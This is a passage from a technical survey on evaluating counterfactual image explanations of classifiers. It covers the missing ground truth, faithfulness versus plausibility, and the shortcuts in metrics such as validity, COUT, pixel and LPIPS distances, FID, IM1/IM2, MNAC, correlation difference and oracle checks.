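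Even an entry in the dictionary may not mean what its name suggests. Bender and colleagues describe DiDAE as "a lens, not a source of semantics". With an ImageNet classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, they found that a direction called "tracks" changed the decision. Edits along it produced views down a receding railway line, often with no carriage left in the picture, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. The images don't show whether the rails, the viewpoint or the missing carriage changed the decision.

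Missing features are harder to notice than misnamed ones, but DiDAE's linear copy of the classifier can help detect some of them. If the copy often disagrees with the classifier on unedited images, the classifier may depend on something the encoder does not represent, or represents in a way that a linear model cannot use. Close agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because when a shortcut and the true feature nearly always occur together, a copy that uses only one of them can still agree with the classifier on almost every ordinary image.

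## The missing ground truth

Researchers can score a classifier against a test set because people have labelled every image in it. No test set contains the correct counterfactual for a given photograph and trained classifier, and collecting more data would not supply one. Someone could photograph the same person with and without a smile, but the pair would only show what smiling looks like, not what a particular network responds to.

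### Many edits are valid at once

The invented hair classifier labels an image "blond" when 2a + b is above 3, where a stands for hair and b for background. The factual image is at (2, 1), so an edit that lowers a by s and b by t reaches the boundary whenever 2s + t = 2. Infinitely many counterfactuals meet this condition, including the three already described, (1.5, 0) and (1.9, −0.8). All of them are true of the classifier, so picking one requires a distance measure, which the researcher has to choose because the classifier doesn't provide one.

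Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods return clearly different counterfactuals, that the usual criteria often conflict, and that no method is best overall. He describes a way to combine several methods by pooling their counterfactuals, discarding any that another one beats on some criterion and at least equals on the rest, and picking the remaining one closest to an ideal score.

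When the criteria are distance and the number of changed factors, the procedure keeps (1.2, 0.6) because it is nearest and (1, 1) because it changes one factor at a distance of 1. It discards (2, −1), which also changes one factor but at a distance of 2, even though this is the edit a developer would most want to see.

### The right edit depends on the classifier

Suppose a second classifier labels an image "blond" when a + 2b is above 3. In a dataset where a and b are always equal, both classifiers compute 3a, so they agree on every image and have the same accuracy. But for the image at (2, 1), changing the label by editing only the background requires lowering b by 2 for the first classifier and by 0.5 for the second. A reference image at (2, 0.5), made for the second classifier, would not change the first one's decision.

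Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, found a related effect in real networks. For each of several frozen, pretrained encoders, they trained multiple linear classifier heads, the final layer that turns an encoder's vector into class scores. The heads were trained on the same data with the same settings, and only their random starting weights differed. They then ran the same search on every head. The search starts from an image's vector, takes gradient steps that raise the score of the runner-up class while staying within a fixed radius, and stops when the label changes or it reaches the step limit.

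The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest values across heads, in percentage points. Success is the share of images whose label the search changed. ViT and DINOv2 are transformer encoders.

| Images | Encoder | Gap in accuracy | Gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50 | 0 | 13 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50 | 1 | 12 |
| MNIST | ViT | 1 | 22 |
| MNIST | DINOv2 | 3 | 26 |
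| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 2 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |

Accuracy barely changed, except for DINOv2 on chest X-rays. Gemou and colleagues attribute the variation in success to the position of each head's boundary. When they strengthened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the average distance from the images to the boundary changed. Success was lower when this distance was larger, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Distance to the boundary predicted success better than accuracy did, and adding the distance to nearby examples of the target class improved the prediction further.

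Some of the variation may come from the search itself, because a head with larger weights produces larger gradients and so longer steps. Gemou and colleagues found that their rankings of models were broadly stable under other search settings, though changing the step size or the radius affected them more than changing the optimiser. The search also moves vectors without ever producing an image, so the experiment shows that equally accurate classifiers differ in how easily a nearby vector changes their decision, but not that a person would see different edits.

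Results varied even more between encoders. On MNIST, ResNet-50 and ViT differed by at most 1 point in accuracy but by 65 points in success. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the same radius can be a much larger move in one encoder's space than in another's.

### Faithful to the classifier or convincing to people

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, gives the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead calls an explanation plausible if it is consistent with the data, and faithful if it is consistent with what the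 model has learned about the data.

When a classifier relies on the background, a faithful counterfactual can edit the background, but a human judge who expects a dark-haired person will call that edit a failure. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) builds this judgement into its definitions by counting an edited image as adversarial if the classifier's decision changes but the true class does not. By that rule, the image with the darkened background is an adversarial example, even though anyone can see the change.

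*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) takes the opposite approach, with a method meant to produce plausible counterfactuals only where the model has learned plausible features. For one ensemble of simple networks, the counterfactuals remained implausible, and the paper interprets this as an accurate picture of what the ensemble had learned. That may be right, but a poor search for counterfactuals could also produce implausible ones.

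In 2026, Bender and colleagues defined faithfulness without reference to human opinion. A faithful counterfactual lies on the data manifold, its close neighbours on the manifold also receive the new class, and the change from the factual image is nearly parallel to w, the direction perpendicular to the local decision boundary, with a cosine near 1 or −1. For the hair classifier, w is (2, 1), so the absolute cosine is 1 for the nearest counterfactual, 0.89 for the hair edit and 0.45 for the background edit. The background edit scores lowest, although it describes the classifier correctly. Nobody can check these conditions directly for real images, because the space has too many dimensions and the manifold is unknown.

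### Changes that come from the generator

Suppose a counterfactual removes an earring as well as a smile. The classifier may respond to earrings, or the generator may have failed to reproduce one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* adds a third possibility, that the change is an artefact of the optimisation. A user can put the earring back and run the classifier again, but an edit to a real photograph usually contains many small changes, with far too many combinations to test.

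To control for this problem, Väth and colleagues ran the diffusion search on a network with random weights as well as on six trained classifiers. The random network has learned nothing, so any recognisable object that appears in its images must come from the diffusion model or from the robust classifier that DVCE uses to filter gradients. In the main configuration, none of the control images reached the target class, but they may still have changed.

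The medical paper's method uses no generator. For a scan that the classifier labels tumour-free, it finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour". A tool called ReX identifies a minimal set of pixels in that second scan that is enough for the "tumour" label. The method then shifts the pixel values in a small rectangle of the first scan towards the values in this set, and enlarges the rectangle if the classifier's decision does not change.

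An image model can no longer add changes of its own. But the edited scan may not look like anything a scanner could produce, and the classifier may be reacting to how unusual the patch looks. The paper treats this as acceptable because its purpose is to expose faults such as a harmless alteration making the classifier report disease.

### What the user needs

The same paper distinguishes auditing a classifier from modelling a disease. Images that model a disease must be clinically realistic, but images for an audit only need to show what changes the classifier's decision. For the hair classifier, a developer looking for shortcuts wants the background edit at (2, −1), while someone who wants to know how close the decision was needs the nearest point, (1.2, 0.6). A similar conflict arose with LeapFactual's galaxy images, where the counterfactuals that made better training data revealed less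 about the decision boundary.

Preferences also vary with experience. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose among heat maps for animal photographs. Respondents who had used explanation methods before leaned towards a method based on learned prototypes, while newcomers preferred one based on concepts. The survey did not test understanding or include counterfactuals, but it suggests that a reference explanation approved by one audience may not suit another.

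### Images that answer a causal question

Some researchers generate counterfactual images to answer questions about the world, such as what a person would look like if they were older. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier's prediction is always an effect of the image, while the true label may be a cause of the image. For example, pneumonia causes the cloudy areas on an X-ray, and the X-ray causes the classifier's output.

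Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. If the patient had been healthy, the X-ray would have shown clear lungs and the same marker. For the classifier to output "healthy", the marker would have to change, but the lungs could stay cloudy. Both images are correct counterfactuals, but only the one with the changed marker explains the classifier.

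In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) generate medical images without a classifier by swapping the features that distinguish a set of patients from a set of healthy people. They regard independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage, and it is one for studying a disease. But if the marker appears mainly on patients' X-rays, such a method might change it whether or not a given classifier relies on it.

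Even the causal question can be read in more than one way. Kladny and colleagues use handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher brightness. An interventional counterfactual brightens a digit without changing its thickness, because the intervention cuts the causal link. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the causal laws intact, so the brighter digit is also thicker.

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared VAEs, hierarchical VAEs (which have many layers of latent variables) and GANs on digits, faces and brain scans. Each model follows a causal graph in which certain attributes, called the parents of the image, directly affect how it looks. Write F(x, p, p*) for the image that a model makes from x when the parents change from p to p*. True images for the changed parents don't exist, so the tests check properties that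 any causal counterfactual should have. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three of them from axioms of causal reasoning:

- Composition is the distance between x and F(x, p, p). If no attribute changes, the model should return the original image.
- Effectiveness compares p* with the attributes that a separate predictor finds in F(x, p, p*). The new image should show what the user asked for.
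- Reversibility is the distance between x and F(F(x, p, p*), p*, p). Changing the attributes and then changing them back should restore the original.

Melistas and colleagues used composition and effectiveness but left out reversibility, because some interventions cannot be undone. They added FID to measure realism and Counterfactual Latent Divergence, which is computed in a latent space, to measure how little changes besides the intervention. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) still defines all three original measures.

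No single measure is enough to compare these methods. On coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues tested a model that returns every image unchanged. It had perfect composition and reversibility, but its images showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, which is about chance. A VAE that generated new digits without using the original image reached 97.1%, with a composition error of 19.0. When the same VAE did use the original image, it reached 98.7% with an error of 6.0. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three measures show which model is better only when one model leads on all of them.

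The choice of distance also affects which method scores best. On faces with a simple causal graph, Melistas and colleagues found that the GAN had the lowest composition error when measured in pixels, at 115 against 128 for the VAE and 129 for the hierarchical VAE, even though it visibly altered faces and backgrounds. Under LPIPS, the hierarchical VAE had the lowest error, at 0.06 against about 0.29 for the other two.

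Composition can also test the generator in an explanation method. Running the method's encoder and decoder without pushing the image towards the target class shows how much of the visible difference is reconstruction error, but provides no information about the classifier.

Measuring the effectiveness of a causal counterfactual ideally requires an oracle that knows the true attributes. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that in practice researchers substitute trained predictors, which can learn shortcuts. When Monteiro and colleagues trained a predictor on digits whose colour was correlated with their class, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. An explanation needs no oracle, because the requested change is in the output of the classifier under study, which anyone with access can run. Effectiveness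 here means validity, which is whether that output changes as requested. A predictor of true hair colour would reject the edit that darkens only the background, even though that edit changes the classifier's output and is therefore valid.

With most methods, reversing the search does not recover the original image. The smallest possible edit takes the hair image from (2, 1) to just past (1.2, 0.6). Searching back towards "blond" then stops just across the boundary, far from (2, 1). Mirror-CFE's full reflection is an exception, since reflecting a point twice returns it to its starting place in feature space. For most methods, a poor reversibility score may only mean that the edits are small.

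### Substitutes for a correct answer

Most evaluations rely on proxy metrics, formulas that each measure one property a good counterfactual should have. These metrics are easy to compute and repeat, but a method can score well by optimising the formula directly. Stefanowski notes that tests without human participants dominate research on explanations, and cites a review of 381 papers, of which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating explanations in more depth.

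Researchers can plant a shortcut in artificial data, such as a copyright tag that appears mostly on smiling faces. If the classifier has learned the shortcut, they know one feature that a faithful edit should be able to change. Even then, no single edited image is the correct one, and a method that finds a large planted tag may miss a subtler feature in real photographs.

Human judges can tell whether an edit is visible and looks real, but not whether it is faithful, because they cannot see from the picture alone what the classifier has learned. Väth and colleagues add that such judgements are subjective, do not scale to large datasets, and are often made on examples the researchers picked by hand.

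A test of use measures whether counterfactuals help someone do a task, such as predicting the classifier's next decision or repairing the classifier. Bender and colleagues (2025) favour repair, with a program in place of the human user, because this test gives higher scores to explanations that improve the classifier than to those that only match what people expect. The result also depends on how well the user, human or simulated, interprets the images, so a failed repair does not prove that the counterfactuals were wrong.

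## Standard metrics for flips, distance and realism

Papers usually compare counterfactual methods in a table, with a row for each method and a column for each proxy metric. Every metric has a shortcut, a way to score well without explaining anything. Three deliberately bad methods make these shortcuts easy to find. The first returns the factual image unchanged, the second runs an adversarial attack, and the third ignores the factual image and always returns the same typical example of the target class.

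### Flips: validity and COUT

For N counterfactuals, validity, or the flip rate, is

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ₙ) = y′ₙ]

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction matches the target and 0 otherwise, so a perfect score is 1. The unchanged copy scores 0, but the other two bad methods score at or near 1. In Khorram and Li's comparison, a standard adversarial attack reached a validity of 0.998 on MNIST and 1.0 on images of clothing. A stock picture that the classifier assigns to the target class also scores 1.

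Validity also affects the other metrics, because many papers compute them only on counterfactuals that flipped the classifier's decision. A method that succeeds only on easy images can therefore look excellent. In Bender and colleagues' tests on artificial squares, for example, ACE flipped only 3.4% of decisions but scored 99.5 out of 100 for sparsity.

Khorram and Li introduced COUT, short for counterfactual transition, to measure how quickly the decision changes as the edit is applied in stages:

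1. Measure how much each pixel differs between the factual image and the counterfactual.
2. Paste the counterfactual's pixels into the factual image in T batches, starting with the largest differences.
3. After each batch, record the classifier's probabilities for the original class y and the target class y′.
4. Average each probability over the whole transition and subtract one average from the other.

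With x⁽ᵗ⁾ for the image after t batches and fₖ for the probability of class k, the formulas are

AUPCₖ = (1/T) Σ ½ [fₖ(x⁽ᵗ⁾) + fₖ(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

COUT = AUPC_y′ − AUPC_y

COUT runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. In a hypothetical example, a two-class classifier gives the target class probabilities of 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1 as four batches of pixels are inserted. The average by the trapezoidal rule is 0.75 for the target class and 0.25 for the original class, so COUT is 0.5. If the probabilities are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, COUT is −0.5, although both edits are valid and end with the same confidence.

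COUT therefore rewards edits in which a few strongly changed pixels cause most of the change in the classifier's prediction. The attack in Khorram and Li's test scored 0.471 on MNIST, against 0.948 for their own method, C3LT. But an attack concentrated on a few pixels could probably score much higher, and so could a stock picture that differs from the factual image in a few decisive places. An edit that evenly darkens the background may score poorly even if the classifier relies on the background. Its pixels all change by similar amounts, so the order of pasting is almost arbitrary and the probability may rise only near the end. The intermediate images are also patchworks unlike anything in the training data, so the score depends partly on how the classifier handles unfamiliar images.

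A change that raises COUT can lower the flip rate. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le et al., 2025) presents ECED, which edits only the region a heat map marks as important for the original class. In a test on 100 images, shrinking this region raised COUT from 0.79 to 0.84 but lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

COUT also depends on the target class's final probability. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which introduced FastDiME, found that ACE had a much better COUT. It attributes this to ACE needing only to cross the decision boundary, whereas FastDiME maximises the target class's probability. But the formula suggests that stopping near the boundary would lower COUT, because in a two-class task an edit whose target probability never exceeds 0.5 cannot score above 0. ACE more likely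 scores better because it concentrates its changes in fewer pixels.

### Distance: L1, L2 and LPIPS

The two pixel distances are

L1 = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| and L2 = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

where i runs over all pixel values. Lower is better, and the unchanged copy gets a perfect 0 on both.

L1 and L2 distances treat diffuse edits differently. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives an L1 distance of 7.84, and so does changing eight pixels by 0.98. The L2 distances are 0.28 and 2.77, so the faint change that nobody can see counts as much smaller under L2. Neither distance takes the position of the pixels into account, so eight scattered dots score the same as one new eight-pixel stroke. Moran's index, which measures whether changed pixels lie close together, was meant to account for position.

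Papers also scale the distances differently. Khorram and Li divide L1 by the number of pixel values and report 0.072 for C3LT on MNIST. Luu and colleagues report the undivided sum, which is 6,733 for one version of ECED on images of zebras and sorrel horses. Their images have 786,432 values each, so the average change is about 0.009 per value.

LPIPS compares two images by running both through a pretrained network, normalising the activations at each position, and adding up weighted squared differences over several layers. A low value means that the two sets of activations are similar. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. An unchanged copy of the input scores 0, and a faint adversarial change may score close to 0.

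LPIPS values are hard to compare between papers because the papers use different networks. Sometimes they are hard to compare even within a single paper. For faces, Chowdhury and colleagues report an LPIPS of 46.41 for C3LT and 0.051 for their own method, Mirror-CFE, but the two values are probably on different scales.

Papers also use the same metric under different names. Chowdhury and colleagues use LPIPS to measure sparsity, though it does not count semantic factors. In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues use it to measure diversity. They ran each method five times on the same image and compared the results with one another, so a higher score is better. DiME scored 0.213, and the two versions of DiVE scored 0.044 and 0.086. Random differences in a background or a pendant count towards this score as much as a second reason for the classifier's decision does.

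### FID and the split-sample version

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. A pretrained Inception network turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in the factual set F and the counterfactual set C:

FID = ‖μ_F − μ_C‖² + Tr( Σ_F + Σ_C − 2(Σ_F Σ_C)^½ )

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the factual images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the counterfactuals average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, FID is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A lower FID is better. The second term penalises a method whose images are all alike, so the stock picture gets a poor score.

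FID cannot assess a single image, and it depends heavily on the number of images in the sets. DiME's FID on the CelebA smile task is 3.17 in the main comparison but 50.2 in a small-sample experiment in the same paper. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore used the same number of successful counterfactuals to compute FID for every variant in that experiment. The variant that used the noisy images' gradients flipped only 19.7% of decisions, but its FID was 50.5, almost the same as DiME's.

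FID also varies with the network that extracts the features and with the experimental setup. On the same MNIST digit pairs, Khorram and Li report an FID of 22.8 for C3LT, while Chowdhury and colleagues report 8.95 using features from an autoencoder they trained themselves. DVCE's FID for zebras and sorrel horses is 33.1 in a table compiled by Guo and colleagues, but Luu and colleagues measured 124.9 with a different classifier. Luu and colleagues' tables also combine results for different classifiers. On faces, their own method explains a VGG-16, while the ACE results they copied are for a DenseNet.

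A more basic problem with FID is that counterfactuals share most of their pixels with their factual images. If FID compares the counterfactuals with those same images, unchanged copies score exactly 0. Schrodi and colleagues describe a strong bias towards methods that barely alter the pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues confirmed the bias by showing that ACE's images had a low FID before the final clean-up, even though they could contain visible artefacts.

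Their remedy was split FID:

1. Divide the factual images into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute the FID between the counterfactuals made from A and the factual images in B.
3. Do the same with the halves swapped, and average the two results.

No counterfactual then meets its own factual image. Luu and colleagues list both versions for CelebA-HQ:

| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: split FID | Age: FID | Age: split FID |
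|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (L1) | 3.21 | 20.2 | 5.31 | 21.7 |
| ECED | 7.56 | 24.9 | 12.4 | 31.6 |
| ACE (L2) | 6.93 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 27.8 |

On the smile task, DiME's FID is more than five times that of ACE with an L1 penalty, but its split FID is only about a third higher. On the age task, the order of the other three methods reverses, with ECED falling from second place to last.

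Split FID removes the pairing, but an unchanged copy of the input can still score well. The factual images in A are real photographs, so they should resemble those in B as closely as any method's output could. Their score would not be 0, because two random halves of a dataset always differ a little. Without that score as a baseline, nobody can tell whether ACE's 20.2 is close to the best possible. The result also depends on how the images are divided.

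### IM1 and IM2

Van Looveren and Klaise wanted a realism score for single images that also checks the class. They train one autoencoder on each class and another, AE, on all classes. Write AE_y′ for the target class's autoencoder and AE_y for the original class's. The scores are

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_y′(x′)‖² / ( ‖x′ − AE_y(x′)‖² + ε )

IM2 = ‖AE_y′(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / ( ‖x′‖₁ + ε )

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An IM1 below 1 means that the target class's autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original class's does, which suggests that the image is closer to the target class. A low IM2 means that the target class's autoencoder and the general one reconstruct the image in nearly the same way. Lower is better for both.

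The following reconstruction errors are invented. Each row is an attempt to turn a 5 into a 6.

| Counterfactual | Error of the "6" autoencoder | Error of the "5" autoencoder | IM1 (ignoring ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 6 | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |
| A 5 with a few altered pixels | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| A patch of noise | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |

The noise gets a better IM1 score than the altered 5, even though neither autoencoder can reconstruct the noise. IM1 is the ratio of the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors, so it shows which class an image is closer to, but not whether the image is close to either. The stock picture should score well on both IM1 and IM2, because neither formula includes the factual image.

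In Van Looveren and Klaise's example, the unreadable 3 made from a 5 had an IM1 of 1.81 and the readable 6 had 1.04. Even the good counterfactual scored slightly above 1, so a threshold of 1 is not a reliable test of quality. IM2 separated them less clearly, at 0.15 and 0.12. Adding the prototype term to the plain search lowered the average IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16, over 1,500 counterfactuals for each version. The term pulls images towards typical members of another class, and IM1 also gives better scores to such images.

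Khorram and Li computed most of these metrics for the same methods. Their MNIST results below include CEM, which searches over pixels; ExplainGAN, which fills a masked region with generated content; and region swapping, the early method of Goyal and colleagues.

| Method | Validity | L1 | FID | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 0.999 | 0.072 | 22.8 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| ExplainGAN | 0.997 | 0.074 | 41.1 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
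| CEM | 0.469 | 0.016 | 50.0 | 1.68 | 1.08 |
| Region swapping | 0.231 | 0.055 | 47.5 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.998 | 0.229 | 203.1 | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| Real images of the target class | – | – | 8.4 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The attack has nearly perfect validity, but its FID is about nine times C3LT's. Like the patch of noise in the invented example, it has a better IM1 than CEM or region swapping, but its IM2 is the worst in the table. CEM has by far the smallest L1 distance but reaches the target class less than half the time.

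The row of real images is a useful baseline that many comparisons lack. On images of clothing, C3LT had an IM2 of 0.093 and real images had 0.12, so a lower IM2 does not always mean a more realistic image. Both IM metrics become impractical with many classes because each class needs its own autoencoder, which means 1,000 for ImageNet. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested several of these metrics on three methods, as the next section describes.

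### Metrics for faces

Face verification accuracy measures the share of counterfactuals that still show the same person as the original image. A face recognition network turns both images into vectors, and the pair counts as the same person if the cosine similarity is above 0.5. Good methods now reach 100%, so newer papers also report face similarity, the average cosine similarity across pairs.

An unchanged copy of the input image gets a perfect score on both distance and realism, and methods that often fail to flip the classifier's prediction benefit in a similar way. When Jeanneret and colleagues gave DiVE more optimisation steps, its flip rate on the smile task roughly doubled, and its face verification accuracy fell from 97.3% to 73.4%. On the age task, face verification accuracy fell from 98.2% to 52.2%.

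The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC), the last column in the earlier comparison of diffusion methods, counts how many of CelebA's 40 labelled attributes an edit changes, according to a network trained to predict them. A lower score is meant to indicate a more focused edit, but a method may score higher because it changes attributes the classifier depends on. For example, if a smile classifier has learned to respond to lipstick, an edit that adds lipstick reveals that dependence but raises the MNAC.

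A very low count is suspicious too. ECED averages 0.84 on the age task, and since each image's count is a whole number, at least 16% of the counterfactuals must have changed no attribute. If the count includes the target attribute, as the definition suggests, the network detected no change of age in those images, although ECED was supposed to make people look older or younger. Either the network made mistakes or some of the edits were close to adversarial.

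Jeanneret and colleagues proposed correlation difference (CD) because of MNAC's problem with correlated attributes. For a target attribute q, such as smiling, they take its correlation c(q, a) with every other attribute a in the dataset. They then apply the method M to many images and compute c_M(q, a), the correlation between the changes in q and the changes in a. The metric adds up the gaps:

CD = Σₐ |c(q, a) − c_M(q, a)|

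Suppose smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.6 in the data. A method whose edits change them together with a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.1 to the total, while one whose smile edits leave the cheekbones alone adds 0.6. Lower is better, so CD can penalise exactly the isolated edits that MNAC rewards. The CelebA-HQ smile results from Luu and colleagues show the conflict:

| Method | Face similarity | MNAC | CD |
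|---|---|---|---|
| ECED | 0.90 | 1.32 | 5.08 |
| ACE (L1) | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| ACE (L2) | 0.84 | 1.87 | 2.21 |
| DiME | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.82 |

CD ranks the four methods in the opposite order to MNAC. The two rankings also differ on the age task, but they are not exact opposites. Luu and colleagues write that MNAC addresses the limitations of CD, whereas Jeanneret and colleagues argued when they introduced CD that it addresses the limitations of MNAC.

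Neither metric measures what the classifier has learned. CD uses correlations in the dataset, which the classifier may not use. Jeanneret and colleagues show that c(q, a) equals the correlation between differences in q and differences in a over random pairs of images. Replacing every face with a randomly chosen photograph of someone else would therefore give a CD close to 0, apart from the network's errors, without explaining anything about the classifier.

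### Correlated columns

An unchanged copy of the factual image gets a perfect score on L1, L2, LPIPS, ordinary FID and both identity metrics. A method that makes very small edits will tend to do well on all six, and six wins in a table look much stronger than one. If two methods are equally good, the chance that a particular one wins all six columns is 1 in 64 when the columns are independent, but 1 in 2 when they always agree. Averaging a method's rank over all columns also favors small edits, because it counts closeness to the factual image six times and validity once.

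Chowdhury and colleagues observed this overlap in their Mirror-CFE experiments. They report that L1, LPIPS and FID correlate strongly and rank the methods similarly, but give no coefficients. Their published results, which have seven rows per dataset, including two for Mirror-CFE, yield the following rank correlations. A value of 1 means two metrics order the rows identically, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

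| Dataset | L1 and LPIPS | L1 and FID | LPIPS and FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Blood cells | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

With seven rows, a correlation below about 0.79 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The claim holds well for clothing, but on the other two datasets L1 gives fairly different results from LPIPS and FID.

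Chowdhury and colleagues also found that high validity tends to go with large distances. REVISE and CEM had many of the best distance and FID scores, but their validity ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. On digits, REVISE had the lowest L1 and FID in the table and a validity of 0.02, meaning that 98% of its images did not reach the target class. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that such scores may come from adversarial examples, but most of these images are better described as failed attempts, because an adversarial example changes the classifier's decision.

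Mirror-CFE's ablation also shows that good distance and realism scores do not guarantee validity. A version that passed the factual image's features to the decoder unedited produced near-copies of the faces. It beat the full method on L1 (0.07 against 0.08), LPIPS (0.02 against 0.05) and FID (4.20 against 8.97), but its validity was 0.03, compared with 0.94 for the full method.

### Whether to report realism and proximity

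Most papers on counterfactual images report some of these scores, but Bender and colleagues used none of them to evaluate DiDAE in 2026. They object that FID scores a set of images, while a user sees one explanation at a time. They also argue that an edit can score well on proximity by spreading many small changes over the image, whereas a readable counterfactual changes one factor clearly. They instead used semantic sparsity, checks with a second classifier, and whether the counterfactuals help repair the classifier.

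The first objection holds for FID but not for LPIPS, IM1 or IM2, which score individual images. The second applies most strongly to L2. L1 penalises a clear change to a large area, such as a darker background, but does not favour diffuse edits over concentrated ones. Both objections are good reasons not to rank methods by these scores.

However, without a realism metric, a method can score well by making unrealistic edits, as the DiDAE results show. On the blond hair task, SCE flipped both the classifier and a second classifier trained to imitate it for 96.5% of the factual images, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. Yet a random sample showed that SCE often did this by painting masks and textures onto faces. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not penalise such edits, and they ask readers to look at 16 unselected examples instead. They do not report FID over the full set, which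 could indicate how common the problem was. Their repair procedure does check realism, discarding counterfactuals outside the data distribution before they reach the classifier's training set.

Distance metrics also capture changes that their sparsity score misses. On CelebA, that score uses an encoder that measures only blondness and apparent sex. If an edit also removes a pair of glasses or replaces the background, the score may not change, but L1 and LPIPS would. Distances computed on embeddings, covered in a later section, can also miss changes that the encoder doesn't represent.

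Realism and distance scores are therefore useful as warning signs. They are most informative when methods have similar flip rates on the same images and the table includes real photographs as a baseline. The adversarial attack's FID of 203, against 8.4 for real digits, clearly shows that something is wrong. But on the CelebA-HQ smile task, CLEAR's FID of 2.18 and FiRe's 1.98 are too close to show which method explains the classifier better.

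## Second classifiers as a check on adversarial changes

An adversarial change alters an image so little that it scores well on distance metrics and often on realism metrics. Running a second classifier on the edited image can help detect it. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to respond similarly to visible features such as hair colour, but they may respond differently to a faint pattern that never occurs in those photographs, because the training data does not determine how much weight it should get.

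The invented hair classifier scores an image 2a + b + 10c and labels it "blond" above 3, where a stands for hair, b for background and c for the faint pattern. Suppose a second network uses the same threshold but scores the image 2a + b − 4c. The factual image, with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, scores 5 on both. Lowering c to −0.21, an invisible edit, lowers the first score to 2.9 but raises the second to 5.84, so only the first network stops outputting "blond". Visibly darkening the hair to a = 0.95 lowers both scores to 2.9, so both networks stop outputting "blond".

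The second network can be an oracle classifier, trained on the true labels, or a surrogate classifier, trained to reproduce the outputs of the classifier under study. The choice matters most when the classifier under study relies on a shortcut.

### The oracle score and the Label Variation Score

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed this check in 2021, after finding that existing metrics often gave good scores to tiny changes that no person would accept as an explanation. They assumed that such changes are specific to one model. Their oracle score is the share of counterfactuals on which the classifier under study, f, and an oracle, o, give the same answer:

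oracle score = (1/|C|) Σ 1[f(x′) = o(x′)]

C is the set of counterfactuals. In their experiments, it contains only those that changed f's decision, so agreement means that the oracle also assigns the image to the new class.

The Label Variation Score (LVS) needs a dataset with several labels per image. For each label l, a separate oracle oₗ returns probabilities for the possible values of that label. The score compares these probabilities before and after the edit:

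LVSₗ = (1/|X|) Σ JS( oₗ(x), oₗ(x′) )

X is the set of factual images. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If an edit lowers the probability of "smiling" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a divergence of only 0.01.

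A good edit should have a high LVS for the label it targets and a low one for unrelated labels. Related labels may fall in between. For example, an edit that adds makeup will probably also change the prediction for lipstick, and a person has to decide whether that is acceptable. The score cannot detect changes to attributes the dataset doesn't label. It also doesn't show the direction of a change, so adding lipstick and removing it can give the same value. The metric is called the "Latent Variable Score" once in the study's introduction, but the metric compares classifier outputs, not latent vectors.

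### A dataset where only ten pixels matter

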